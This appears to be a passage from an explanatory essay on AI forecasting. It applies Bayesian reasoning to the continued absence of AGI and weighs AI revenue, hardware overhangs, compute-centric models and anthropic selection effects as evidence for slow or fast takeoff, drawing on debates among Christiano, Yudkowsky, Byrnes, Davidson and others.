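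A forecast of no AGI by 2030 can't be proved wrong before 2030 unless AGI arrives. Sceptics can make their view testable sooner only by also predicting what AI will be unable to do by some earlier date, as Marcus did with his ten tasks. Broad timelines are also hard to test. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If no such AI exists at the end of 2027, that won't prove his forecast wrong, since he gave that outcome a 75% chance. But if he learns nothing else in the meantime, his median should move from 2034 to about 2039.

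## Why growing use of weaker AI is said to favour a slow takeoff

Suppose a person gives a fast takeoff a 40% chance, whether AGI arrives in 2030 or in 2130. Another year without AGI changes their view of the date but not the 40%. However long AGI remains absent, its absence is equally likely under a fast or a slow takeoff, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The ratio would differ from 1 only for someone who links the speed to the date, for example because computing power builds up while researchers look for a missing insight.

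If AI sales grow from millions of dollars to billions and then trillions while AGI is still absent, weaker AI is having the large economic effects that a slow takeoff requires, and there are fewer ways left for a fast takeoff to happen.

### How to measure a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expects people to build slightly weaker AI before the most powerful kind, and the weaker AI to transform the world first.

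By Christiano's best-known test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles in 23 years. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff, by this test, at about a third.

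Christiano meant a fast takeoff to be more abrupt than any growth in history. But one set of estimates shows two earlier cases, both around the agricultural revolution, in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. He suspects that better data will show these jumps to be less abrupt.

World output may show little effect from AI until very late, whether takeoff is slow or fast. Christiano therefore also looks at how much AI earns in a year before it is powerful enough to double world output annually, which gives earlier evidence. In a slow takeoff, he expects general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before that point. In a fast one, the figure could be anywhere from $10 million to about $10 trillion.

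### The argument from revenue

Christiano turned this measure into a likelihood ratio in 2023. The range from $10 million to $10 trillion covers six factors of ten. He supposed that someone who expects a fast takeoff, but doesn't know how much AI will be earning when it begins, gives it a one-in-six chance of beginning within each factor of ten.

He guessed that large, general deep learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023, two factors of ten above the bottom of the range. Under fast takeoff, there was therefore a one-third chance that takeoff would begin before that point, and it had not begun. Under slow takeoff, there was no chance of this, because AI must earn far more first. The absence of takeoff by that point is therefore 1 / (2/3), or 3/2, times as probable under slow takeoff as under fast. If AI earned $100 billion and takeoff still had not begun, the ratio would be 3,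 because fast takeoff implies a two-thirds chance that it would have begun by then.

In general, if the range runs from L to U and AI earns x a year, the ratio in favour of slow takeoff is

log(U/L) / log(U/x)

This ratio is one divided by fast takeoff's survival probability, which here depends on AI's revenue instead of the number of years that have passed. The ratio would double if revenue rose from $1 billion to $100 billion in one year, but ten years with revenue constant at $1 billion would add nothing to the case for slow takeoff.

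Christiano later suggested that $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, would be a more generous upper limit for fast takeoff. This higher limit adds a seventh factor of ten and lowers the ratio at $100 billion from 3 to 7/3.

### The same calculation with 2026 revenue

AI's annualised revenue now appears to have passed $100 billion. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had exceeded $65 billion by the end of July. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Together, these figures total about $135 billion.

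Both figures are unaudited run rates, which project recent sales over a full year. When sales are growing, a company's run rate is higher than its revenue over the past twelve months. But the sum leaves out every other AI developer. Christiano also warned that revenue depends on unimportant accounting questions, such as whether a transaction happens within a firm or between two firms. For example, OpenAI would record a sale if a search company bought its service, but no one records a sale if the search company uses its own model.

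The table gives the ratio in favour of slow takeoff for Christiano's two ranges and for two narrower ones.

| Where fast takeoff puts AI's revenue when takeoff begins | $1 billion (2023) | $100 billion | $135 billion (2026) | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
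| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

On Christiano's first range, someone who began with even odds of a fast takeoff should now put the probability at about 24%. Someone who still put it at one in three in 2023, having already accounted for the first billion dollars, should update only on the growth since then and lower it to 19%.

Uncertainty about the accounts matters little, because the calculation uses logarithms. If the true figure is half of $135 billion, the ratio falls only from 3.2 to 2.8. The choice of range matters much more, and the last row shows a range that makes all revenue so far irrelevant.

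Christiano thought that AI's costs might be a more reliable measure than its revenue, especially if technology companies reinvest most of what AI produces. Four of these companies planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, which would give a ratio of 5.3 if all of it were for AI. But some of it is for other things, and much of the rest is made in the hope that AI will earn more later. Such spending shows that investors expect AI to be very valuable, which is weaker evidence for a slow takeoff than customers already paying for it.

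### Whether fast takeoff predicts anything about today's AI

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected to the whole procedure. He thinks a fast takeoff is probable, meaning that AI will transform everything less than two years after people widely know how AGI algorithms work. In his view, no early form of AGI exists yet, and language models are not one. His belief in fast takeoff therefore gives him no basis for predicting how much language models will earn, and he said Christiano had no right to assign him an even spread from $10 million to $10 trillion.

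Byrnes compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which does not predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be silly to claim the law implies an even spread of possible half-lives, from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and then criticise the law for a poor forecast. A physicist would estimate the half-life from other knowledge about nuclei. Byrnes would likewise forecast the revenue of language models from what they can do and how large their markets are.

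Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed has to include a claim about weaker AI. If weaker AI transforms the world before AGI arrives, the takeoff is slow, whatever happens when AGI arrives. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff therefore expects that weaker AI won't transform the world first. Christiano accepted that Byrnes might consider only the growth in revenue from $1 trillion to $10 trillion improbable, in which case the evidence against a fast takeoff would arrive only during that growth.

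Byrnes suggested that AI without AGI could become as important as the internet, the car or the printing press, and then level off. Christiano asked him how likely each plateau was, and on what principle such AI could reach $1 trillion a year but not $10 trillion. Byrnes defended the low end of the range better than the high end. He argued that nobody reasonable could have expected AI without AGI to stay below $1 billion forever, because the translation industry alone was supposedly worth about $60 billion a year and tourists were using poor machine translation in the 1990s. He admitted, though, that he was guessing what people would have said beforehand.

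This is a good objection to the lower limit. The third row of the table removes everything below $1 billion, so the growth up to 2023 no longer counts and the ratio for 2026 falls from 3.2 to 2.1. Christiano's reply holds for the upper limit. A fast takeoff by his definition is incompatible with weaker AI earning $50 trillion a year beforehand, whereas conservation of energy is compatible with any half-life. At $5 trillion, even the range in the last row would give a ratio of 3.3.

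Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Byrnes's definition of a fast takeoff doesn't depend on what happens to the economy before AGI. Language models could change the economy enormously, and AGI could still transform everything within two years of someone discovering how to build it. That takeoff would be fast by Byrnes's definition and slow by Christiano's. Revenue from language models, however large, therefore wouldn't count against a fast takeoff as Byrnes defines it.

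Byrnes also pointed out that the same evidence can be counted twice. He agreed that anyone surprised by what language models can do has to change their mind, but he couldn't see what else they would then learn from sales of $1 billion, which is tiny next to an information technology industry worth over $1 trillion a year. Christiano answered that it had not been obvious in advance that models trained to imitate people could handle customer support, write marketing copy or help software engineers. He used revenue as a rough measure of how general the systems were. Someone who has already counted each of those abilities should therefore give less weight to revenue.

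Christiano drew a second conclusion from the same progress, this time about whether scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world. He thought rapid growth in revenue and investment was practically certain if it would and had perhaps a 25% chance if it would not, a likelihood ratio of four. He said he had moved from 25% to 50%, which triples the odds, while the full factor of four would have taken him to 57%. This is mainly evidence about timelines, since someone could accept it and still expect the last stage of the scaling to be abrupt.

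### What each side said in 2021

Christiano guessed that fast takeoff implies an even spread. Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of fast takeoff, described what he expected in a long discussion with Christiano, in which they tried to find something they could bet on (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

| Before takeoff | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Keeps growing at about 5% a year | Doubles over four years |
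| An AI industry worth $100 billion | Possible | Easily reached |
| AI revenue and investment in the trillions | "pretty darn prohibited" | Expected |
| AI that speeds up AI research | May go largely unused | Gradually speeds up the whole field |

Yudkowsky thought that even if weaker AI was very capable, regulation and bureaucracy would keep most of its benefits out of economic statistics. He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the years of delay came from getting permission to sell it. Similarly, he thought a company whose AI ended the world might have been able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology, but approval would have been due a few years after everyone was dead. Christiano doubted that every country would refuse to build the factories, robots and solar panels that AI made possible.

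AI's present revenue of $135 billion is within the range that both Christiano and Yudkowsky allowed. Christiano thought AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year merely by taking over existing spending on technology research. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred-billion-dollar industry in romantic chatbots, and said that if he had to bet on a sudden leap in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product like those or OpenAI's programming assistant Codex. When Christiano asked whether ten years of large economic effects without AGI would surprise him, Yudkowsky said it would only mildly. So a ratio of 3.2 is too high a measure of how far revenue has counted against Yudkowsky's view in particular. Most of what he ruled out involves revenues several times larger than today's.

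Their forecasts for Codex show how little the two views disagreed about the near future. Christiano suggested that its revenue might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. Five doublings from $10 million would give $320 million by 2026. If revenue from AI programming tools has grown about as fast as AI revenue as a whole, which has risen about fivefold a year since 2023, it is now far higher than that. Christiano would then have underestimated the speed of growth, but this would not show that the growth came in jumps.

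Using revenue as evidence about takeoff also depends on AGI coming from the kind of AI that earns it. In a later conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) agreed that Christiano's view depends on something like this. Yudkowsky had brought up EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames. An outside estimate suggested that its predecessor needed about four times as many. Yudkowsky thought that AGI might likewise come from an area where few people had been working. Christiano replied that a fourfold gain was not shocking on a test that had received so little effort. He expected any research close to transforming the world to have far more people and money behind it than language models had in 2021.

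He also said that major AI applications arising from clever insights in uncrowded fields would seriously challenge his view. The money since invested in language models fits his view, because the most capable systems of 2026 come from the most crowded part of the industry. But if AGI needs a method that a small group finds elsewhere, we can infer little from OpenAI's revenue about how abruptly that method will take effect. Yudkowsky's examples were the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor, which both came from small projects within much larger fields.

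### Evidence that runs one way until the end

Supporters of fast takeoff could complain that revenue will never be evidence for their view. Christiano agrees, and thinks this is unavoidable. In his example, Alice believes that the world will end at a fixed time, and Bob believes that it will end at a random moment before then. If the fixed time is an hour away, every minute the world survives is evidence against Bob's view, and after 45 minutes the odds of Alice being right rather than Bob have quadrupled.

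This is consistent with the rule that if one outcome would lower a probability, another must be able to raise it. On Christiano's first range, someone who began at even odds gave a 34% chance to a fast takeoff beginning before AI's revenue reached $135 billion, which would have raised their probability of fast takeoff to 100%. They gave a 66% chance to no fast takeoff beginning by then, which is what happened and lowers the probability to 24%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 50%, the probability they started with.

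Christiano offered to bet that world output would grow by 10% in some year before AI ended the world. He noted that Yudkowsky could not collect until "the end of days". Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if it clearly came from AI, would look like the start of Christiano's scenario, though it would not quite contradict his own view.

In the comments that followed, they found one earlier test that could favour Yudkowsky: whether AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, and Christiano's first estimate was below 4%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. On those figures, the result favours Yudkowsky by at least four to one, a stronger result than the revenue gives Christiano on either of his ranges.

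The two ratios shouldn't simply cancel, because the olympiad is less direct evidence about takeoff. Christiano had said that a gold medal could well come before AI had massive economic effects, and that only such an early date would surprise him. His error is a reason to trust him less when he says sudden gains in ability are unlikely, but it doesn't show that such gains will reach the economy all at once.

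### When poor results from AI favour a fast takeoff

Some people who expect a fast takeoff treat AI's commercial disappointments as support for their view. They argue that regulation or the limits of narrow systems could prevent weaker AI from achieving much, and that a laboratory could still build AGI without any earlier success in the market. The failures of narrow AI would even make a system that can generalise look more valuable.

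The usual reply is that such failures are better evidence against early AGI than for a fast takeoff, but they can be evidence for both conclusions. Suppose a person gives equal weight to the four combinations of near or distant AGI and slow or fast takeoff. They think disappointing results have only a 20% chance if AGI is near and takeoff will be slow, because AI should then already be changing the economy, and an 80% chance in each of the other three cases.

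| Possibility | Weight before | Chance of disappointing results | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI near, slow takeoff | 25% | 20% | 8% |
| AGI near, fast takeoff | 25% | 80% | 31% |
| AGI far off, slow takeoff | 25% | 80% | 31% |
| AGI far off, fast takeoff | 25% | 80% | 31% |

Disappointing results raise the probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to 62% and lower the probability that AGI is near from 50% to 38%. The probability of a fast takeoff would rise from 50% to 80% for someone certain that AGI was near, and would not change for someone certain that it was far off.

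A third possible explanation for poor results is that AI's abilities improve gradually, but adoption lags so far behind that the economy hardly changes. This would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's measures, but it wouldn't seem sudden to anyone who followed the research.

Whether AI's 2026 results are disappointing depends on when a person expects AGI. Revenue of $135 billion is enormous for such a young industry, but it is only about 0.1% of world output. To reach even $10 trillion a year by autumn 2030, revenue would have to nearly triple every year. It has grown faster than that since 2023, so someone who expects AGI around 2030, after a slow takeoff, can keep both beliefs for now. They would have to reconsider if revenue grew by only half in 2027.

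### Whether the output test has started

In 2025 a critic of claims that the slow-takeoff view was prevailing pointed out that world output had not begun to double unusually fast, and that AI had no visible effect on it. By Christiano's best-known test, takeoff had not started, so there had been little chance to see whether it would be slow. The critic added that if AGI arrived within a couple of years, in a world that AI had barely changed, Christiano himself would have to call the takeoff fast.

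The first part of this objection is right that the output test can't be settled until world output doubles in four years or in one. This doesn't refute the argument from revenue, because each level of revenue that AI passes without a takeoff can change the odds long before then. But the argument has only ruled out takeoffs that begin while AI is a small business, and Christiano would call some later takeoffs fast too.

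The critic's second point becomes stronger with every year of ordinary growth. Suppose world output first doubles within a single year in 2030. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would have to double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. If it grows by 3% in 2026, it would have to grow by about 25% a year for the next three years. Anyone who expects explosive growth by 2030 therefore has to expect either a fast takeoff or an almost immediate boom. Another participant in the debate, who thought AI's abilities were growing much faster than its economic value, was willing to bet at two to one that Christiano's prediction would fail.

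Output statistics could also fail to show a transformation. Suppose AI made goods that account for half the cost of a fixed basket ten times cheaper to produce and left the rest unchanged. The basket would cost 55% of its old price, so the same money would buy 1.8 times as much. If AI made those goods ten thousand times cheaper instead, the money would still buy only about twice as much as before, because the unchanged goods would account for nearly all of the cost. A very large difference in what AI can do would then appear as a small difference in growth, and a takeoff could be well under way before the four-year doubling was complete.

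## How the date of arrival and the speed of takeoff are linked

If the date AGI arrives is unrelated to the speed of takeoff, another year without AGI is evidence only about the date. But they could be connected in two ways. A long wait can change the world in which AGI arrives, which could make takeoff faster or slower. It can also be evidence about what has been holding AGI back, which may help predict how fast takeoff will be.

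### Computers that pile up during the wait

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a popular argument for expecting human-level AI before 2060. The argument is that affordable computers will exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades, and that the software will probably follow within two more. Critics usually attack the second step, because people could have fast enough computers and still not know how to program them. Sandberg's blog post about the same work, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), explains what these critics should expect of takeoff, by which he means the growth in AI's abilities after the first human-level system.

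If hardware is the obstacle, researchers will build human-level AI about as soon as the largest computer they can afford is powerful enough. They will have little computing power for extra copies, so further growth will require more hardware. If software is the obstacle, computers will keep improving long after they are powerful enough to run a human-level AI. Whoever writes the software can run many copies at once, or a faster or larger version. This spare computing power is called a hardware overhang.

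The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses such overhangs in *Superintelligence* (2014). He treats the speed of takeoff as the effort put into improving an AI system divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. An overhang lowers recalcitrance, because developers can make the system more capable just by giving it computers that already exist.

The overhang grows until the software arrives. Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate, a budget that can just pay for the computing power to run one copy of the software will pay for 16 copies ten years later and about a thousand after 25 years. If a billion dollars could buy a computer as powerful as a brain in 2000, it would buy about 1,350 of them in 2026 and 21,600 in 2036.

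Sandberg concludes that an optimist about software should expect an early takeoff that at first grows only as fast as hardware does, while a pessimist should expect a late and very sharp one. He finds it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff both late and smooth. Most societies would also be unprepared for a late breakthrough, since few people keep up precautions against something they stopped expecting after decades of disappointing results.

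He argued that software was the obstacle, since computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. He thought that inventions depend on one another, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten. This view was reasonable in 2010, but deep learning began advancing rapidly two years later, and more compute has since brought large gains in ability.

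### Developers who already use all the compute they can get

A natural reply in 2026 is that AI companies no longer leave useful computers idle. They train their largest models on about as much compute as they can get. If AGI needs only a larger training run, somebody will do that run soon after it becomes affordable. This is Sandberg's hardware case, in which takeoff starts gradually.

The reply is right about training, but running a model takes far less computation than training it. The number of copies that the training computers can run afterwards is

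training compute / (length of training in seconds × compute per second for one copy)

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson guesses that AGI would take 10^36 FLOP to train with 2020 methods and 10^16 FLOP per second to run. If training lasted four months, or about 10^7 seconds, the same computers could then run ten trillion copies. If each copy took the same computing power to run, a training requirement of 10^31 FLOP would allow 100 million copies, and one of 10^28 FLOP would allow 100,000. Below 10^28 FLOP, Davidson thinks there might be too few copies to speed up research much. So even a developer that uses all its computers for training has an overhang when training ends, meaning that it can immediately run many copies, and the overhang is larger if AGI took more computation to train.

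Weaker AI could use up some of this overhang before AGI arrives. Davidson expects that if nobody can train AGI by about 2035, there will be enough computers to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI systems of the time. Developers could have these systems think for longer, or produce many answers and keep the best. OpenAI found that choosing among 100 solutions to a mathematics problem helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thinks such methods could bring AGI forward by about five years. The spare computers would then already be making weaker AI more useful, so the arrival of AGI would be less abrupt.

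The copies would also need computers for their experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a takeoff in which AI improves its own software so quickly that it needs no new hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60% chance that such a takeoff would fit more than three years of progress into less than one. The main objection is that research needs both labour and compute, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do. Economists often represent this with a formula of the following kind, shown here with equal weights:

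pace of research = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, and both equal 1 just before AGI. A lower ρ means labour is a poorer substitute for compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2, at which even unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold.

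With that value of ρ, a thousand times as much labour makes research about 10 times faster, and 16,000 times as much makes it about 16 times faster. Waiting ten more years, which multiplies the number of copies by 16, therefore makes takeoff only about 1.6 times as steep. If ρ were zero, research speed would have no upper limit, and the same ten years would make takeoff four times as steep. The overhang makes a late takeoff steeper in both cases, but how much steeper depends on ρ, which nobody has measured for AI researchers working at this scale.

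### Easy AGI and hard AGI in Davidson's model

Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and take less than a year of adjustment. His best guess is that developers need 10,000 times as much effective compute for the second kind of AI as for the first. That is four orders of magnitude, though he thinks anything from one to eight is plausible.

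If only human investment drove progress, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, and takeoff would last about eight years. In a more detailed simulation, takeoff lasts about twelve years, or five when AI does part of the research. Davidson also ran the simulation thousands of times with different inputs, for two views of how hard AGI is to build.

| Median compute needed for AGI, with 2020 methods | Median date | Median length of takeoff | Middle 80% of takeoffs |
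|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 FLOP | 2043 | 2.9 years | 0.8 to 12.5 years |
| 10^31 FLOP | 2033 | 1.7 years | 0.5 to 6.1 years |

In these results, earlier AGI goes with a faster takeoff, the opposite of Sandberg's conclusion. One reason is that if AGI is only a few orders of magnitude beyond today's systems, the gap between 20% and 100% must be even smaller.

The other reason is that developers can grow their largest training run very quickly while it uses only a small share of the world's AI chips. Davidson estimated that this share could rise by three to four orders of magnitude at the time he wrote, but that only one or two would remain by 2030. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising and by about 0.4 afterwards. Without help from AI, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take about six years at the first rate and ten at the second.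 Waiting therefore causes a slower takeoff, because developers use up the easiest increases before takeoff begins.

The relation between date and speed reverses if we hold the difficulty of AGI fixed. Davidson finds that shortening takeoff by two years then delays AGI by three. Suppose the 20% milestone comes in 2040 and AGI in 2043. If takeoff lasted one year instead of three, the 20% milestone would come in 2045 and AGI in 2046, so researchers would work without much help from AI for five more years.

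If AGI arrives late, the reason could be that it was very hard to build, which suggests a slower takeoff, or that weaker AI gave researchers little help until the end, which suggests a faster one. We can't tell these explanations apart from the date alone, so we also need to look at how much AI helps researchers. METR estimates that AI has already contributed to a doubling of Anthropic's pace. If AGI is still absent many years after that acceleration, it will be hard to argue that AI becomes useful for research only just before AGI.

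Davidson's model also allows the late and smooth takeoff that Sandberg found hard to defend, but Davidson finds it hard to produce a takeoff longer than ten years unless AGI needs a very large amount of compute, at least 10^38 FLOP. The model assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current methods, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that AGI needs a different kind of method. Davidson separately gives about a 6% chance to a large jump in ability around the human level.

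### Whether an insight is all that is missing

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that AGI does need a different method. Byrnes thinks there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack, and his evidence is the human brain. In his view, the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units, and the whole design has to fit in a rather small genome. Yet people have used this one design to invent farming, computers and rockets.

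Byrnes guesses that someone who knew the algorithm could train a human-level AI from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card. That would take about a thousandth of the compute developers used to train language models in 2022. If he is right, researchers have had enough compute for years, and AGI is absent because nobody has had the right idea. By the time someone has it, there will already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies. He expects that getting from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research, which he contrasts with the millions required in *AI 2027*'s scenario.

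The absence of AGI is evidence for a single missing idea only if one already accepts that AGI requires little compute, because AGI would also be absent today if it required 10^36 FLOP. Some training runs have used more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime, but this doesn't show that a single idea would make current methods as efficient as brains.

One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear in a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier, but he gives some examples, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. If the proof announced in November 2026 holds up, it supports his argument in that a solvable problem resisted mathematicians for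 167 years. But it also supports the other side, because a language model helped to solve the problem, and Byrnes had expected language models to be only ordinary research tools in the search for his missing algorithm.

Other critics accept that an idea may be missing but doubt that takeoff would be abrupt. Evolution works in small steps that are each useful, so the brain's method might combine about twenty innovations. Researchers who found a few of them could build a crude version, perhaps joined to a language model, and run it on an enormous cluster. One critic expects such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. On this view, plentiful hardware makes takeoff smoother because it lets people use the new method while it is still inefficient.

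Byrnes answers that the new method won't do anything language models can't do until nearly all its parts are in place. Another participant compared the problem to copying a steam engine part by part, where the copy may not run until the last part is fitted. The parts may depend on one another in this way, but that is an extra assumption. A missing insight makes an abrupt takeoff possible, but the takeoff will be abrupt only if few insights remain or none is much use without the rest.

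### Whether the wait shows that AGI needs scale

The continued absence of AGI can also be read as evidence for a slow takeoff. If one clever idea and a modest computer were enough to build AGI, thousands of researchers would have had many chances to find that idea by now. If AGI instead needs very large training runs and many accumulated improvements, there was no reason to expect it yet.

The absence of AGI supports this reading more strongly if the idea was supposed to be easy to find. Suppose hardware has been sufficient since 2000. If researchers had a 3% chance of finding the idea each year, the probability of 26 years without success is 45%. If they had a 0.5% chance, the probability is 88%. The wait is therefore decent evidence against an insight that was easy to find, but very weak evidence against one that was hard to find.

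Some people go further and suggest that a fast takeoff will happen within about ten years or not at all. One reader attributed this position to a commenter who expected AI to beat people at almost everything by around 2030. The commenter thought there was about an 80% chance that AI could then become vastly more intelligent within a few rounds of development, but that the gains might level off for lack of good data. If AI takes much longer to match people, such a limit is a likely reason, and it would also stop AI from going far beyond them.

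This reasoning works only if a fast takeoff has to come from present methods. A missing insight is just as hard to find after ten years, and the overhang it could exploit keeps growing. In another discussion, a commenter drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar deadline. If language models haven't automated AI research by 2030 to 2032, when the rapid growth in compute has to slow, they would conclude that AGI probably needs a new method. They expected takeoff to be faster with such a method than with language models.

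### Three hypotheses at once

Combining date and speed in the same hypotheses makes it easier to see how waiting affects beliefs about takeoff. Suppose a person gives 30% to a fast takeoff caused by an insight, 50% to a slow takeoff through scaling, and 20% to AGI being impossible or beyond this century, and then some years pass without AGI. The table shows the updated probabilities in two cases, one where AGI was expected sooner under the insight hypothesis and one where it was expected sooner under the scaling hypothesis.

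| | Fast, by insight | Slow, by scaling | Impossible or beyond this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before the wait | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Survival probability, insight expected sooner | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Weight after the wait | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| Survival probability, scaling expected sooner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight after the wait | 35% | 36% | 29% |

Among futures in which AGI arrives this century, the chance of a fast takeoff starts at 37.5%. It falls to 27% in the first case, where the insight view implied an earlier arrival, and rises to 49% in the second.

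The direction of the change therefore depends on which view implied earlier AGI. If both views had a survival probability of 0.65, the weights would become 27%, 45% and 28%, and the chance of a fast takeoff given AGI this century would stay at 37.5%. The claim about ten years is an extreme version of the first case. If the insight view's probability is spread evenly over ten years, its survival probability is 0.5 after five years and zero after ten.

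The hardware overhang isn't in this table because it affects how abrupt a fast takeoff would be, not how likely the insight view is to be true. A ten-year wait might lower the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 20% but let whoever finds the insight run 16 times as many copies, so anyone planning for a fast takeoff would have to prepare for a less likely but more abrupt one.

### Which camp expected AGI sooner

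Not everyone who expects an abrupt takeoff expects it early. Sandberg associated a sharp takeoff with a late date, and Byrnes gave AGI "probably 5–25 years" in 2025, adding that nobody really knows. Those who expect current methods to be enough disagree just as much about the date. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* favoured the late 2020s, whereas Davidson's main simulation has a median of 2043. Scaling doesn't guarantee a long takeoff either, since *AI 2027* has AI go from roughly human level to superintelligence in less than a year.

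We can compare some of these forecasts by interpolating between Davidson's published percentiles and spreading Byrnes's probability evenly from mid-2030 to mid-2050. The even spread is our simplification of Byrnes's forecast.

| View | Chance of AGI by the end of 2026 | Chance of AGI by autumn 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: a missing insight, very abrupt takeoff | 0% | 16% |
| Davidson, median requirement 10^31 FLOP: takeoff of about 1.7 years | 10% | 50% |
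| Davidson, median requirement 10^36 FLOP: takeoff of about 2.9 years | 4% | 23% |

So far, the absence of AGI hardly distinguishes these views. The likelihood ratio between Byrnes's view and the easier version of scaling is only 1/0.90, or about 1.1. If AGI is still absent in autumn 2033, the ratio will be 0.84/0.50, or about 1.7.

The continued absence of AGI would then make both a more abrupt takeoff and a slower one more probable. Someone who began with equal weight on the three views would end with 40% on Byrnes's, 24% on easy scaling and 36% on hard scaling. Only easy scaling, which predicts an early date and a takeoff of intermediate length, would become less probable.

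Other evidence could do more to resolve this dispute than the date AGI arrives. Byrnes predicts that language models will never be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. If one did, that would be strong evidence against his view, whenever it happened.

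## Whether we could have observed anything else

Every calculation so far assumes that if AGI had arrived, people would have been around to see it. Some people who expect a fast takeoff think AGI would kill everyone. If they are right and AGI had arrived in 2020, nobody would be alive in 2026 to notice.

Some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them, and philosophers call the resulting bias an observation selection effect. If AGI's absence is all that anyone could ever observe, it may seem to be no evidence about how likely AGI was.

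### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out this effect for disasters such as supervolcanic eruptions. They mention AI as a man-made risk but concentrate on natural ones. Let P be the chance of a disaster in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. The probability that survivors find a disaster in their past is then

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

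If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to 1/11, or about 9%. The true chance is 5.5 times as high, and that ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history when the event would certainly have killed everyone. The "shadow" in their title is the range of past disasters that would have left nobody alive to discover them.

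AGI that kills everyone is a case where Q is zero. Suppose such AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 on a high-risk view, and a 5% chance on a low-risk view. To keep the example simple, AGI that people survive is impossible on both views. Two observers start with even odds between the views and survive the period. The one who counts survival as ordinary evidence now assigns the high-risk view 34% (odds of 50:95), while the one who discounts survival altogether stays at 50%. If the chances on each view are the same again for the next ten years, the first observer puts the risk of extinction at about 21% and the second at 27.5%.

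### What survival adds to the record

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but denies that it shows a bias. The factor of 5.5 describes the record survivors should expect if they already know P. In practice they know the record and want to estimate P, and their survival is itself evidence that P is low. Thomas compares ignoring that evidence to base-rate neglect, the mistake of interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

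Suppose survivors look back over eleven periods, find one eruption, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 or 1/11. Q is still 10%.

| Evidence | Odds of the lower chance to the higher |
|---|---|
| Humanity survived all eleven periods | 281:1 |
| There was one eruption, given that humanity survived | 1:3.9 |
| Both together | 72:1 |

The second row is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe, which favours the higher chance. But survival favours the lower chance far more strongly. The combined odds are the same as for a coin that lands heads once in eleven tosses, where nobody's survival depends on the result.

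When Q is zero, Thomas compares survival to a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row. The observed frequency of heads, zero, probably slightly underestimates the chance of heads, but anyone watching should still be confident that this chance is very low.

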